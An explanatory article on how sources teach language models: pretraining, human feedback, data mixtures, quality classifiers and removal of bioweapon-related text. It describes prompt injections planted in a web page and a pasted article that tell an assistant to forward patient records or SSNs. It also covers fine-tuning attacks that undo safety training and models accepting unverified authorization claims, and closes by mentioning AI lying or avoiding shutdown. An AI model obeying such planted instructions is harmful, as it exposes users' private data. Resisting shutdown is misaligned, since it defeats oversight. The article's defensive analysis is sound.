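# Which sources a learning system treats as its teachers

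## What it means for a source to teach a model

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train a model on text from websites, datasets, hired writers and other models, and on people's judgements of its answers, rather than entering its knowledge by hand. Some of this material shapes the model far more than the rest.

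The source of a text or judgement is the person or thing it comes from. A source is a teacher if its content changes what a model believes or does. Here, what a model "believes" means what it states as true when people ask in different ways. Source weight is how much a source's content counts.

Suppose a company builds a medical assistant for patients. The developers train it on clinical guidelines and health forum posts, and doctors compare its answers. Later, a patient asks about a drug, and the assistant opens a web page that contains dosing advice and an instruction for AI systems to forward the patient's records to a stranger. The guidelines, forum posts, doctors, patient and web page can all teach the assistant, but in different ways.

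### From random numbers to a working assistant

Every model starts as a large set of numbers, called parameters, with random values. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers usually train it. They first feed it large collections of text, which is called pretraining. This produces a base model, which is generally unfit for practical use. They then show it more specific data to bring out behaviour such as following instructions.

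Pretraining consists of predicting next or missing words across billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet, as *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) explains for non-specialists. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the probability of a whole text as a product with one factor per token (a word or piece of a word):

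p(s) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₖ | s₁, …, sₖ₋₁)

The probability of a text, p(s), is the product of the probabilities the model gives each token given the tokens before it. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, −log p(s), which is larger for less probable text. Suppose a guideline reads "no more than 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours". If the model gives the token "4" a probability of 0.05, the loss on that token is about 3.0. At a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.7, and training on the guideline moves the parameters in that direction. Training on a forum post that recommends 6 grams moves the parameters the other way, because the loss depends on how probable the text is under the model, not on whether it is true.

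Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset. In the version that Liu and colleagues describe, people write good responses to sample prompts and the model learns to imitate them; for the medical assistant, clinicians might write these. Such responses are expensive, and people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. So developers also collect comparisons from raters, the people, models or programs whose judgements of outputs serve as a training signal. A separate reward model then learns to score answers in line with the raters' choices. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, ties the probability of a choice to the gap between two scores:

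P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Reinforcement learning then changes the assistant's parameters so that its answers earn higher scores. Developers add a penalty for straying far from the fine-tuned model, because training can otherwise exploit the reward model's errors instead of improving the answers.

A rater teaches a model without writing any text, which makes it hard to tell what the model is being taught. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several models. When asked who the South African president was, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is good to check recent sources. The rater preferred the longer reply, but the comparison doesn't record why. The rater may have liked the correct name,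 the caution or simply the length, and a reward model fitted to many such choices could learn to favour any of these.

Current models draw on all of these kinds of source. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, lists public web text, public and private datasets, and the output of other models. It also mentions a constitution, in which Anthropic describes the values it wants the model to act on, and crowd workers who choose between responses.

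After training, people use the model by giving it a prompt to continue. In a chat product, the prompt is a list of messages, each labeled with a role that identifies the channel it arrived through. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has five roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person typing. Assistant messages are the model's own replies, and tool messages are the output of programs such as a web search.

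A prompt teaches in a weaker sense than training does. The model computes its answer from its parameters and the prompt, and only the prompt has changed. The web page that the medical assistant opens doesn't change the parameters, so it has no effect on the answers the next patient gets in a new conversation. The page can lose its effect even within one conversation. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, OpenAI's system shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts. But the page can affect later conversations if a product saves notes from one conversation and adds them to later prompts. It can also become a training source if a company puts old conversations into the training data for its next model.

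### Training as a weighted sum over sources

For training, source weight has an exact form. Group the documents by source, and let Lₖ be the average loss on source k. With K sources, developers minimise

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_K L_K

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) sets up pretraining in this way, with the weights as the probabilities of drawing a training text from each source. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DataFlex*, a software framework for controlling training data, go down to single documents:

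L = λ₁ℓ₁ + λ₂ℓ₂ + … + λ_N ℓ_N

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on document i and λᵢ is its weight. Filtering is the special case where every λᵢ is 0 or 1, since a document with weight 0 has no effect on the parameter updates. Weighting by source gives every document from source k the same weight, wₖ divided by the number of documents in that source.

Suppose the medical assistant's developers have 1,000 guideline documents and 99,000 forum posts, all of about the same length. If every document counts equally, guidelines make up 1% of the sum. If the developers raise the guidelines' source weight to 0.5, each guideline counts 99 times as much as each post. They could instead leave the source weights alone and run a quality classifier, a program that scores documents so that they can discard the low scorers. If all the guidelines and 9,000 of the posts remain, the guidelines' share rises to 10%, although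 nobody chose that figure. Filtering documents one at a time still sets source weights as a by-product, and the developers will know those weights only if they count the remaining documents by source.

Developers can apply a weight to a source by drawing its documents more often or by multiplying the loss on them. On average, the two methods push the parameters equally hard. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that methods which revise the weights during training commonly sample every source evenly and adjust the loss instead. In *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training*, Salmani, Worah and colleagues (2025) argue that a single number per source conflates two decisions. They use loss weights to set how far to rely on each source, and sampling weights to steady the updates by drawing more often from sources whose documents push the parameters in widely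 varying directions.

In a simple case, linear regression where every source reports the same underlying relationship with its own random errors, the best weight for a source is inversely proportional to the variance of its errors. If forum posts had nine times the error variance of guidelines, each post should get a ninth of the weight. This result assumes that errors average out to zero, which seems unlikely in a forum whose members repeat one another's wrong dose. More posts from such a forum would only make the wrong answer look better supported.

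The standard objective for a reward model averages over comparisons rather than raters, so a doctor who supplied 500 comparisons counts ten times as much as one who supplied 50, unless the developers correct for it.

### Evidence and instruction

A single number for source weight doesn't distinguish evidence, which is text used to judge what is true, from instruction, which is text the model is meant to obey. This distinction matters a great deal once the assistant is in use. The web page in the medical case may come from a reputable publisher, and the model may have good reason to believe its dosing figures, but it should not obey the page's line about forwarding records. OpenAI's *Model Spec* puts tool outputs and quoted text at its lowest level, "No Authority", which means that by default the model should ignore any commands in them.

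One of the document's examples is close to the medical case. A user pastes in an article of productivity tips and asks for an email summarising it. The article's last line is an instruction to search the user's email for "SSN" and forward any matches to an outside address. In the reply that OpenAI approves, the assistant drafts the summary, points out the stray command and asks whether the user wants it carried out. The command was inside the user's message, without quotation marks, so an assistant relying only on the role label would have given it the user's authority.

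A patient who asks for a leaflet explaining that antibiotics cure flu has the authority to request a leaflet, but no authority over what antibiotics do. The same patient is probably the best available source on their own symptoms, so how much a source counts as evidence also depends on the subject. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the *Model Spec* in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

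Models do not clearly separate following an instruction from believing a claim. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that told it to assert falsehoods, in cases that seemed to involve little harm. A reader cannot tell whether such an answer is based on evidence or on an instruction.

Authority can also pass from one source to another. If a nurse tells the assistant to follow the steps on the hospital's internal site, those steps gain some authority they did not have before. The October 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Model Spec* partly accepts this. It allows models to treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority when doing so fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. A fixed list of trusted and untrusted sources would therefore not be enough, because a model may have good reason to follow a page in one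 conversation but not in another.

### Designed weights and learned weights

The weights in the formulas are designed weights. Developers choose them, or choose a procedure that produces them, and could print them out. A ranking of roles is also a designed weight. A source's learned weight is how much its content changes the model's answers, which depends on how training has changed the parameters.

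A model can learn very different amounts from sources that its developers weight equally. A document barely changes the model if the model already predicts every token with near certainty, whatever the document's weight λ. Ordinary training can also lead a model to learn more from text marked as coming from a source that proved reliable earlier, an effect called implicit meta-learning. Developers don't have to set this preference, and it doesn't appear in the data mixture.

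When the sources are in the prompt, a gap between their stated ranking and the weight a model has learned to give them shows up as disobedience. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, its rule for conflicts between roles, ranks system messages first, then developer, user and tool messages. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini model followed this order, then trained it further on conflicts generated by an attacking model. Its average score across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The ranking stayed the same, so the ten-point gain reflects only a change in learned weight. On one set of conflicts between system and developer messages, however, the score stayed at 86%. OpenAI acknowledges in the *Model Spec* that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

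Behavior can also change for the worse from one model to the next. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. After such an upgrade, a medical assistant could grant more requests from anyone who types "I'm the ward pharmacist", even though its written rules have not changed.

Developers can look up a designed weight in their own records. To find a learned weight, they have to run an experiment in which they change what one source contributes, hold everything else fixed, and compare the model's answers.

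### What a developer or auditor has to ask

Measuring what a model learned from each source of pretraining text starts with which sources survived filtering and what share of the tokens each supplied. The next step is to test how each source affects the model's answers. If guidelines and forum posts disagree about a dose, for example, developers can check which figure the model gives and whether that changes when they retrain it without the forum. An outside auditor may have little information to work with. In its public summary of the training content for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) says that what its web crawlers may encounter includes "most forms of publicly available online data", which is too general to use for calculating any source's weight.

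For judgements, the auditor needs to know who the raters were, how many comparisons each supplied, what guidance they followed and what happened when they disagreed. The auditor should also test what the reward model rewards, for example by comparing its scores for a blunt answer with the right dose and a cautious, polite answer with the wrong one.

For the prompt, the list begins with who can write into each role, which text counts as instructions, and who may delegate the authority to give them. The list should include the company behind the underlying model as well as the hospital and the patient. Anthropic counts itself, the operators who build on its models and the end users as the "principals" whose interests Claude must balance, and it may issue supplementary guidance on subjects such as medical advice. The remaining questions, which have to be tested on a running system, are whether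 the assistant forwards the records when the web page contains an instruction to do so, and whether it changes its own dose figure when the patient insists on a wrong one.

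## Choosing pretraining documents with a quality classifier

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages containing articles and discussions alongside spam, menus and product lists. No one can read billions of pages, so developers often use a quality classifier to decide which ones to keep. The examples they train the classifier on help determine how much the model learns from each website in the crawl. Developers make separate decisions about safety filtering and how much weight to give whole sources.

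### How the filter works

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a study from Apple, set out the standard method:

1. Choose a reference set, a small collection of documents that the developers consider good.
2. Turn each document into an embedding, a list of numbers (384 in the Apple study) that places similar texts close together.
3. Train a binary classifier on equal numbers of reference documents and ordinary crawl pages. The usual choice is logistic regression, a simple formula whose output is a score between 0 and 1. Training pushes the score towards 1 for reference documents and towards 0 for crawl pages.
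4. Score the pages in the crawl.
5. Keep the top fraction k. With k = 10%, a page stays if it outscores nine in ten pages of the crawl.

The crawl pages in step 3 are a random sample, so they include both good and bad pages. The classifier learns to separate the reference set from ordinary web text, and the differences it uses may or may not reflect quality.

OpenAI used a filter of this kind for GPT-3 in 2020. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt it from OpenAI's description, using Wikipedia, books and pages linked from popular Reddit posts as the reference set. Their copy distinguished reference documents from crawl pages with about 92% accuracy. Meta's reference set for LLaMA was pages cited in Wikipedia articles, according to *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024). The developers of DCLM, an open dataset from 2024, moved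 away from encyclopedias and news. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) reports that they trained their classifier on machine-written instruction data and high-scoring posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

The developers of FineWeb-Edu, another open dataset from 2024, used a language model's ratings instead of this kind of reference set. They had a large model rate a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to predict the ratings. Many recent open pipelines work this way. For their French and English GAPERON models, Godey and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B label 500,000 documents as low, medium or high quality. The Chinese company Meituan had GPT-4o rate 500,000 documents on nine scales, including coherence, knowledge and reasoning, as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *CuraWeb*. *Tucano 2 Cool*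 (2026) describes a Portuguese dataset that relies on 700,000 ratings from Qwen2.5-32B. But *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes an educational scorer that was still trained on documents people had annotated.

In these pipelines, the small model scores pages in bulk because running the large one on every page would cost too much. The large model is still a teacher, as a human rater would be, because its ratings help determine which websites supply the training text.

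### What the score measures

Write p_ref(x) for the probability of drawing a document like x from the reference set, and p_web(x) for the probability of drawing one from the crawl. If half the training examples come from each, then among the examples that look like x, the share from the reference set is

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

A perfect classifier would output exactly this number. Dividing the top and bottom by p_web(x) gives s = r / (1 + r), where r = p_ref(x) / p_web(x) is the likelihood ratio. Since s rises whenever r rises, ranking documents by score is the same as ranking them by r. Using unequal numbers of examples would change the scores but not their order.

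Suppose the reference set is a shelf of medical textbooks. Document A, a general introduction to a disease, has a probability of 0.02 under the reference set and 0.04 under the crawl. Document B, a dosing table, has probabilities of 0.01 and 0.005. A scores 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.04) = 0.33, and B scores 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.005) = 0.67. B scores higher, although A is twice as probable in the textbooks, because introductions are common on the web and dosing tables are rare. A cut-off at 0.5 would keep documents like B and remove documents like A.

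Real classifiers only approximate this ratio, and they can rely on any feature that differs between the two sets. Documents in OpenOrca, one of Apple's reference sets, are shorter than those in the web collection, and the classifier gave short pages higher scores. The effect disappeared only when the researchers trained the classifier against web pages of similar length. Some classifiers also process only part of a page. The GAPERON classifier reads at most 512 tokens, so a wrong dose after that point doesn't affect the score.

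### Better benchmark scores, less resemblance

Developers often describe the filter as a way to find more text like the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this by filtering RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens, with several reference sets. These included OpenOrca (questions with model-written answers), KnowledgePile (specialist text), OpenWebMath (mathematical web pages) and ARC-Easy (a benchmark of school science questions). For each set and several values of k, they trained a 350-million-parameter model, which is very small by current standards. They kept k large enough that no model had to see the same text twice.

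Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as the filter became stricter. OpenWebMath was an exception at the smallest k, perhaps because the remaining text was too specialised. Loss on the reference set, however, fell at first and then rose as k shrank, for every reference set except ARC-Easy. With OpenOrca or KnowledgePile and a small k, the model predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl did. If the models had learned their training data well, this means that strict filtering had moved the data away from the reference set.

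The researchers explain this with the likelihood ratio. Some documents in the reference set look like ordinary web text, so they score low, and the filter removes pages like them from the crawl. To check this, the researchers split KnowledgePile into tenths by score. As k shrank, the loss fell steadily on the top tenth and rose sharply on the bottom tenth, and the average over all tenths reproduced the U-shape. The top tenths were also closer to ARC-Easy's questions in the embedding space. The filter therefore in effect selects part of the reference set, in this case the part most useful for the test.

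A comparison with importance sampling, which is designed to match the reference set, unlike the classifier, supports this account. With OpenOrca as the reference set, models trained on importance-sampled text predicted OpenOrca better than models trained on classifier-filtered text, but scored lower on ARC-Easy. Matching the reference set improved benchmark accuracy when that set was ARC-Easy itself.

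Nait Saada and colleagues also report that filtered text beat the reference set, with an accuracy of 53.8% against 50.1%, but that reference set was itself web text that had passed a loose filter. OpenOrca was too small to train on directly, so they used it to select the top 20% of the crawl and treated the result as a new, very large reference set. They then trained a second classifier on that set and kept the top 1%. The experiment shows that a second, stricter pass can help, but it doesn't compare filtered web pages with an equally large collection of hand-picked documents.

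The Apple team proposed a training-based test of whether the classifier's score tracks quality. If one dataset is cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean data should predict even the dirty data better than a model trained on the dirty data does. This mostly held when the researchers made text dirty by scrambling the words in some documents, but it failed when they divided the crawl into bands by classifier score. Bands from the middle did better than both the bottom 30% and the top 5%, possibly because the middle is more varied. The test is demanding, since two bands can differ in subject as well as in cleanliness. Still, the result fits the researchers' advice to use the filter for removing bad text at scale and not for finding a small "golden" subset.

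### How much to keep

There is no general rule for choosing k. In the Apple study, the best value changed with the amount of compute, the reference set and the benchmark, and the researchers found no clear trend once they allowed for noise. Solar Open's developers kept the top 50% of documents by educational score in one training phase and the top 35% in the next.

A strict filter can also leave too little text for training, especially outside English. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), researchers trained test models on 103 billion tokens each. Most were trained on each token at most twice, but keeping only 10% of the Arabic text left so little that the researchers had to copy it ten times.

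With enough compute, it may be better not to filter at all. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five filters to a random sample of Common Crawl with 670 million tokens. The strictest, the full DCLM pipeline, kept 2.1%. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text many times. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results on small compute budgets but the best on the largest, and models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on it than on any filtered version. The test texts were cleaned, educational or machine-written, so the unfiltered sample's advantage did not come from resembling them.

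These results don't contradict Apple's, because Apple trained its models with little compute and had no need to repeat text. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the whole crawl, 240 trillion tokens, would give better results than training on one moderately filtered version once training uses about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far, and they extrapolated it from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. They expect filtering to remain important when compute is the limiting factor.

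Scale doesn't solve the problem of false text that looks like good text. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model will learn "The capital of France is Copenhagen" if it reads it often enough, but they argue that such text is fairly rare in Common Crawl. When GPT-5 mini checked pages against exam questions in medical genetics, it found an average of 2.80 pages that supported the correct answer and 0.23 that contradicted it. A check like this covers only a few subjects.

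Quality classifiers also do not reliably catch false text. Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of the GPT-3 filter on 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets they rate as unreliable. They found no significant difference between the two groups' scores. A medical developer who uses clinical guidelines as the reference set should expect the classifier to pass some wrong advice that reads like a guideline.

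### Fixed rules and model-written ratings

Developers can also filter with fixed rules, such as removing any page with fewer than 50 words. A rule makes it easy to see why a page was removed, but it can fail badly on unusual kinds of text. Li and colleagues found that a common rule against pages with too few alphabetic characters, meant to catch garbled text, also discarded pages full of mathematical formulas. The usual rules would have kept 32.6% of their 39.1 billion documents. After dropping five rules, loosening three, and exempting mathematics, science and code from this stage, they kept 87.3%. They then used model-written ratings to remove about a third of those.

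Filtering rules can have little benefit. AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025), in *TAHAKOM LLM GUIDELINES AND RECIPES*, trained four Arabic models with about 1.2 billion parameters on text from successive stages of filtering. Average accuracy was 33.61% on raw text, 34.00% after the first rules, 33.65% after all of them and 34.03% after removing near-duplicates. These differences could easily be noise. Some developers have not used a quality classifier. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) gives MassiveText, RefinedWeb and Dolma as examples, and treats the value of quality filtering as an open question.

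Model-written ratings can take account of things that rules miss, such as whether an argument hangs together. But the small model that learns to predict them can pick up style instead. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions not to change the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49 out of 5, and scores from two other classifiers rose more. At the usual cut-off of 3, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages, depending on the classifier, went from rejected to accepted. Some of the rise may be deserved, since a rewrite can make a page clearer, but rewriting is also an easy way to get text past a filter.

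Part of the problem is the large model's ratings. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to rate 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's instructions, with three students rating each page. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary pages.

### Whose writing the filters remove

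To find out whose writing the GPT-3 filter kept, Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers and matched the schools to census data. Articles from larger schools and from richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. The individual effects were modest. With other factors held fixed, a doubling of local home values was associated with an average score one percentage point higher. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject mattered much more. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower.

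The subject of a text also affected the filter's scores more than the quality of the writing did. In essays from an English-language exam, the scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12) but varied widely with the essay question. An essay on whether advertisements exaggerate was far more likely to pass than one on whether to travel in a group, a question people tend to answer from personal experience.

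Lucy and colleagues studied a broader set of 10.3 million websites, using the "about" pages where people and organisations describe themselves. They found that several quality classifiers acted as topic filters, so the share of pages removed varied with people's occupations. Fixed rules had a similar effect. One widely used set of rules removed 19% of pages from sites about law and 47% from sites about women's fashion, where much of the content is pictures. Removal rates varied less by region, from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia.

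The evidence on dialect is harder to interpret. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open training datasets for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. They found it in 0.18% of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-V2 and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. When they ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web text, 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference for good text, so a filter with a formal reference set is not always more likely to remove a dialect.

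However, the researchers relied on an automatic detector to find the dialect, and it made many mistakes. Annotators who speak African American Language checked a sample of the texts it had flagged in another web dataset, and they saw features of the dialect in fewer than a third of the high-confidence ones. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a filter might reasonably remove. The comparison of filters used only high-confidence texts, so it may overstate how often filters remove real speech and writing. Deas and colleagues also suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filter, because most of the filters scored transcripts of everyday conversation above tweets and lyrics, but such transcripts are scarce online.

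Developers lack a good reference set in many languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes separate classifiers for 20 languages and a later classifier that covers more than 100. It notes that existing methods either depend on good examples in each language or have been tested only on languages with plenty of text.

Some developers have responded by selecting for diversity as well as quality. Li and colleagues argue that relying on a single quality score narrows the data and that the same bias builds up from one stage of a pipeline to the next. Their sampler combines ratings for writing and content with a measure of diversity across subjects. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the data it selected beat models trained on other leading datasets by 1.8% on average. That supports keeping a wider range of subjects, but it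 doesn't show whether rural students or dialect speakers fare any better, because neither the subject labels nor the benchmarks record who wrote the text.

### Selection towards benchmarks

Developers usually judge a filter by the benchmark scores of models trained on its output, which encourages filters that favour text resembling exams. Godey and colleagues hid 35 benchmark questions, with their answers, among 99,965 web documents and ranked the combined set with four classifiers. DCLM's classifier put all the hidden questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. If such questions have leaked onto the web, keeping only the top 5% of pages makes them about 20 times as common in the training data. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked them high, while GAPERON's, trained on ratings of general quality, did not noticeably favour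 them.

This may help to explain a difference between two generations of the open OLMo models. Godey and colleagues found exact matches for 24% of MMLU's questions in the training data of OLMo 2, which drew on DCLM, compared with 1% for the first OLMo. Some questions are too generic for an exact match to prove a leak, and the method misses reworded copies.

Avoiding exam-like text seems to lower benchmark scores. GAPERON's base models scored well below comparable models on benchmarks, although a language model used as a judge tended to favor their writing. Godey and colleagues had expected lower scores but not such a large gap, and they acknowledge that other training choices may have contributed.

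Other developers openly aim at benchmarks. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025), in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, compared a classifier that ranks pages by their similarity to benchmark questions with one that uses a reference set like DCLM's. The first gave an average score of 53.8% and the second 51.37%, on benchmarks like those the first was built to match. Godey and colleagues are sceptics but have the same incentive to score well. They decided not to remove benchmark questions from their own training data, partly because they would be comparing their models with others whose developers had not removed them thoroughly.

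## Weighting, removing and adding pretraining sources

After filtering, developers decide how much of the training run to devote to each remaining source. They may also remove text on dangerous subjects, even if it is well written, or add text that they have prompted other models to write.

### Setting the mixture

Developers usually set source weights for whole domains, such as web pages, code and encyclopedia articles. The Pile, a large public dataset, contains 24% web data, 9% Wikipedia and 4% code from GitHub, according to *DoReMi* (2023).

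A share determines how many times the model reads a source. If a run has D tokens in total, and a source with n tokens has weight w, then on average

number of readings = w × D / n

Giving a small source a large weight mostly adds repetition, and the model learns less from each repeat. If a 10-billion-token source makes up 5% of a one-trillion-token run, it has to supply 50 billion tokens, so the model trains on it five times. If the medical assistant's guidelines came to only 100 million tokens, the same 5% would mean training on them 500 times. A web crawl of 5 trillion tokens with a weight of 50% would supply 500 billion, so the model would never train on nine-tenths of it.

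Trying out many mixtures at full size would cost too much, so developers experiment on small proxy models. *DoReMi* set out an influential way to do this. The developers first train a small reference model. They then train a second small model, the proxy, and keep adjusting the domain weights as it learns. The adjustment depends on each domain's excess loss, which is the proxy's loss on that domain minus the reference model's loss. Domains with a large excess loss gain weight, and the proxy then works harder on them. In symbols, the proxy's parameters θ and the weights w pull against each other:

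minimise over θ, maximise over w: Σ wₖ (Lₖ(θ) − Lₖ(reference))

Because the weights can shift to whichever domain is doing worst, the proxy can lower this sum only by improving on that domain. The developers average the weights over the whole proxy run and use the averages to train the large model. Training the two small models took 8% as much compute as training the large model.

Suppose the proxy has a loss of 3.2 on forum posts and 1.6 on guidelines, while the reference model has losses of 3.1 and 1.2. The guidelines gain weight because their excess loss is larger, 0.4 against 0.1. The forum posts have the higher loss, but perhaps only because chatty text is hard to predict. Like ordinary loss, excess loss doesn't measure truth, so a forum full of wrong doses could also gain weight if the proxy had been slow to learn them.

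RegMix, a later method, chooses weights by predicting how different mixtures will perform. According to *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026), developers draw many random mixtures, train a tiny model on each and record a chosen result, such as the loss on validation texts. They then fit a regression that predicts this result from the domain proportions, and use it to find a promising mixture for the large model. RegMix's main experiment used 17 domains from the Pile and 512 models with one million parameters, each trained on one billion tokens.

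Developers can learn little from a model that small about the loss a large one will reach, but the method only requires that mixtures rank the same at one million parameters as at one billion. The weights can also change during a run. In *RegMix-D*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) fitted the regression to the tiny models' losses throughout training, which let them predict a good mixture for each stage. They tested this on a one-billion-parameter model trained on 25 billion tokens of the Pile. RegMix-D did better than both RegMix and DoReMi across 13 tasks, and it beat RegMix even with only 128 tiny models.

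Rankings may not carry over to much larger models. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that the best share of knowledge-heavy text grows with model size, while the best shares of mathematics and code shrink, and attributes this to larger models absorbing more knowledge. Tiny models are also trained too little for their results to reveal much about harder skills. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) notes that automated methods like RegMix have worked for simple general abilities but tend to become inaccurate when developers also want good mathematics and code. Many language-model teams experiment on mid-sized models instead, which gives better estimates but costs more than most research institutes can afford.

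These methods take the target and the boundaries between domains as given, and both matter a lot to what the model learns. A mixture chosen to lower the loss on general web text could give medical guidelines almost no weight, while one chosen to raise exam scores might give them a lot. If guidelines and forum posts are in the same "health" domain, changing the domain weights can't favour one over the other.

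### Removing dangerous knowledge

Some developers remove virology papers from pretraining data, even well-written ones that would pass most quality filters, because a model trained on them might help someone build a biological weapon. The concern is greatest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. Developers had earlier trained finished models to withhold dangerous information, but attackers could consistently undo this training within several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

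In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to keep the knowledge out from the start. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and varied only the filtering. A large language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 specialist biology documents, and the filter flagged every page that contained at least two of them. The strong version removed all flagged pages, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. In a weaker version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged pages during the last phase of training and kept many of them. The filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

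The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on it, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version that never shows the options together, and on it the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text, lowered scores further.

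Filtering resisted fine-tuning attacks better than circuit breaking did. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores.

O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability outside biology, on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. Within biology, filtering could remove useful documents. "Pathogen" is one of the flagged terms, and a guideline on hospital infections could easily contain two such terms, so the developers of a medical assistant would want the classifier to give flagged documents a second look. The models were also small and had little dangerous knowledge to lose, since the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the public test.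 A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology, but the experiments don't settle this.

Filtering changes what a model knows but has little effect on how well it can use a document in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore recover much of the removed information, although a person with the same tool could find it without the model. Circuit breaking did stop models from using the abstracts, which is a reason to combine it with filtering, but no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and the abstracts.

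A company that keeps its model on its own servers could use this weakness to control access, by training the model without the dangerous material and connecting it to a specialist library only for users it trusts. Anthropic has studied another way to control access in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). The method confines dual-use knowledge, which has both helpful and harmful uses, to particular modules that the developer can switch on or off. Outsiders know much less about the filters used for commercial models. In August 2025 O'Brien and colleagues noted that some leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but that none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they had checked that it worked.

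The same researchers also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the specialist documents with errors in them, and added the results to the last phase of training. The model's scores on the biology test often went up, although the researchers had expected it to learn false beliefs. They suspect that the false documents made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better, and that the errors, invented separately for each document, didn't form a consistent false account. Developers who add text to a model's training can't assume that it will learn what the text says.

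### Adding text about how AI behaves

Pretraining data contains a lot of writing about AI, from science fiction to research papers on how AI systems might deceive people. A model that learns from this text how AI systems behave may act the same way when a prompt tells it that it is an AI assistant. Researchers call this feared effect self-fulfilling misalignment. Behaviour is misaligned when it goes against what the developers intended, as when a model lies to its users or tries to avoid being shut down.

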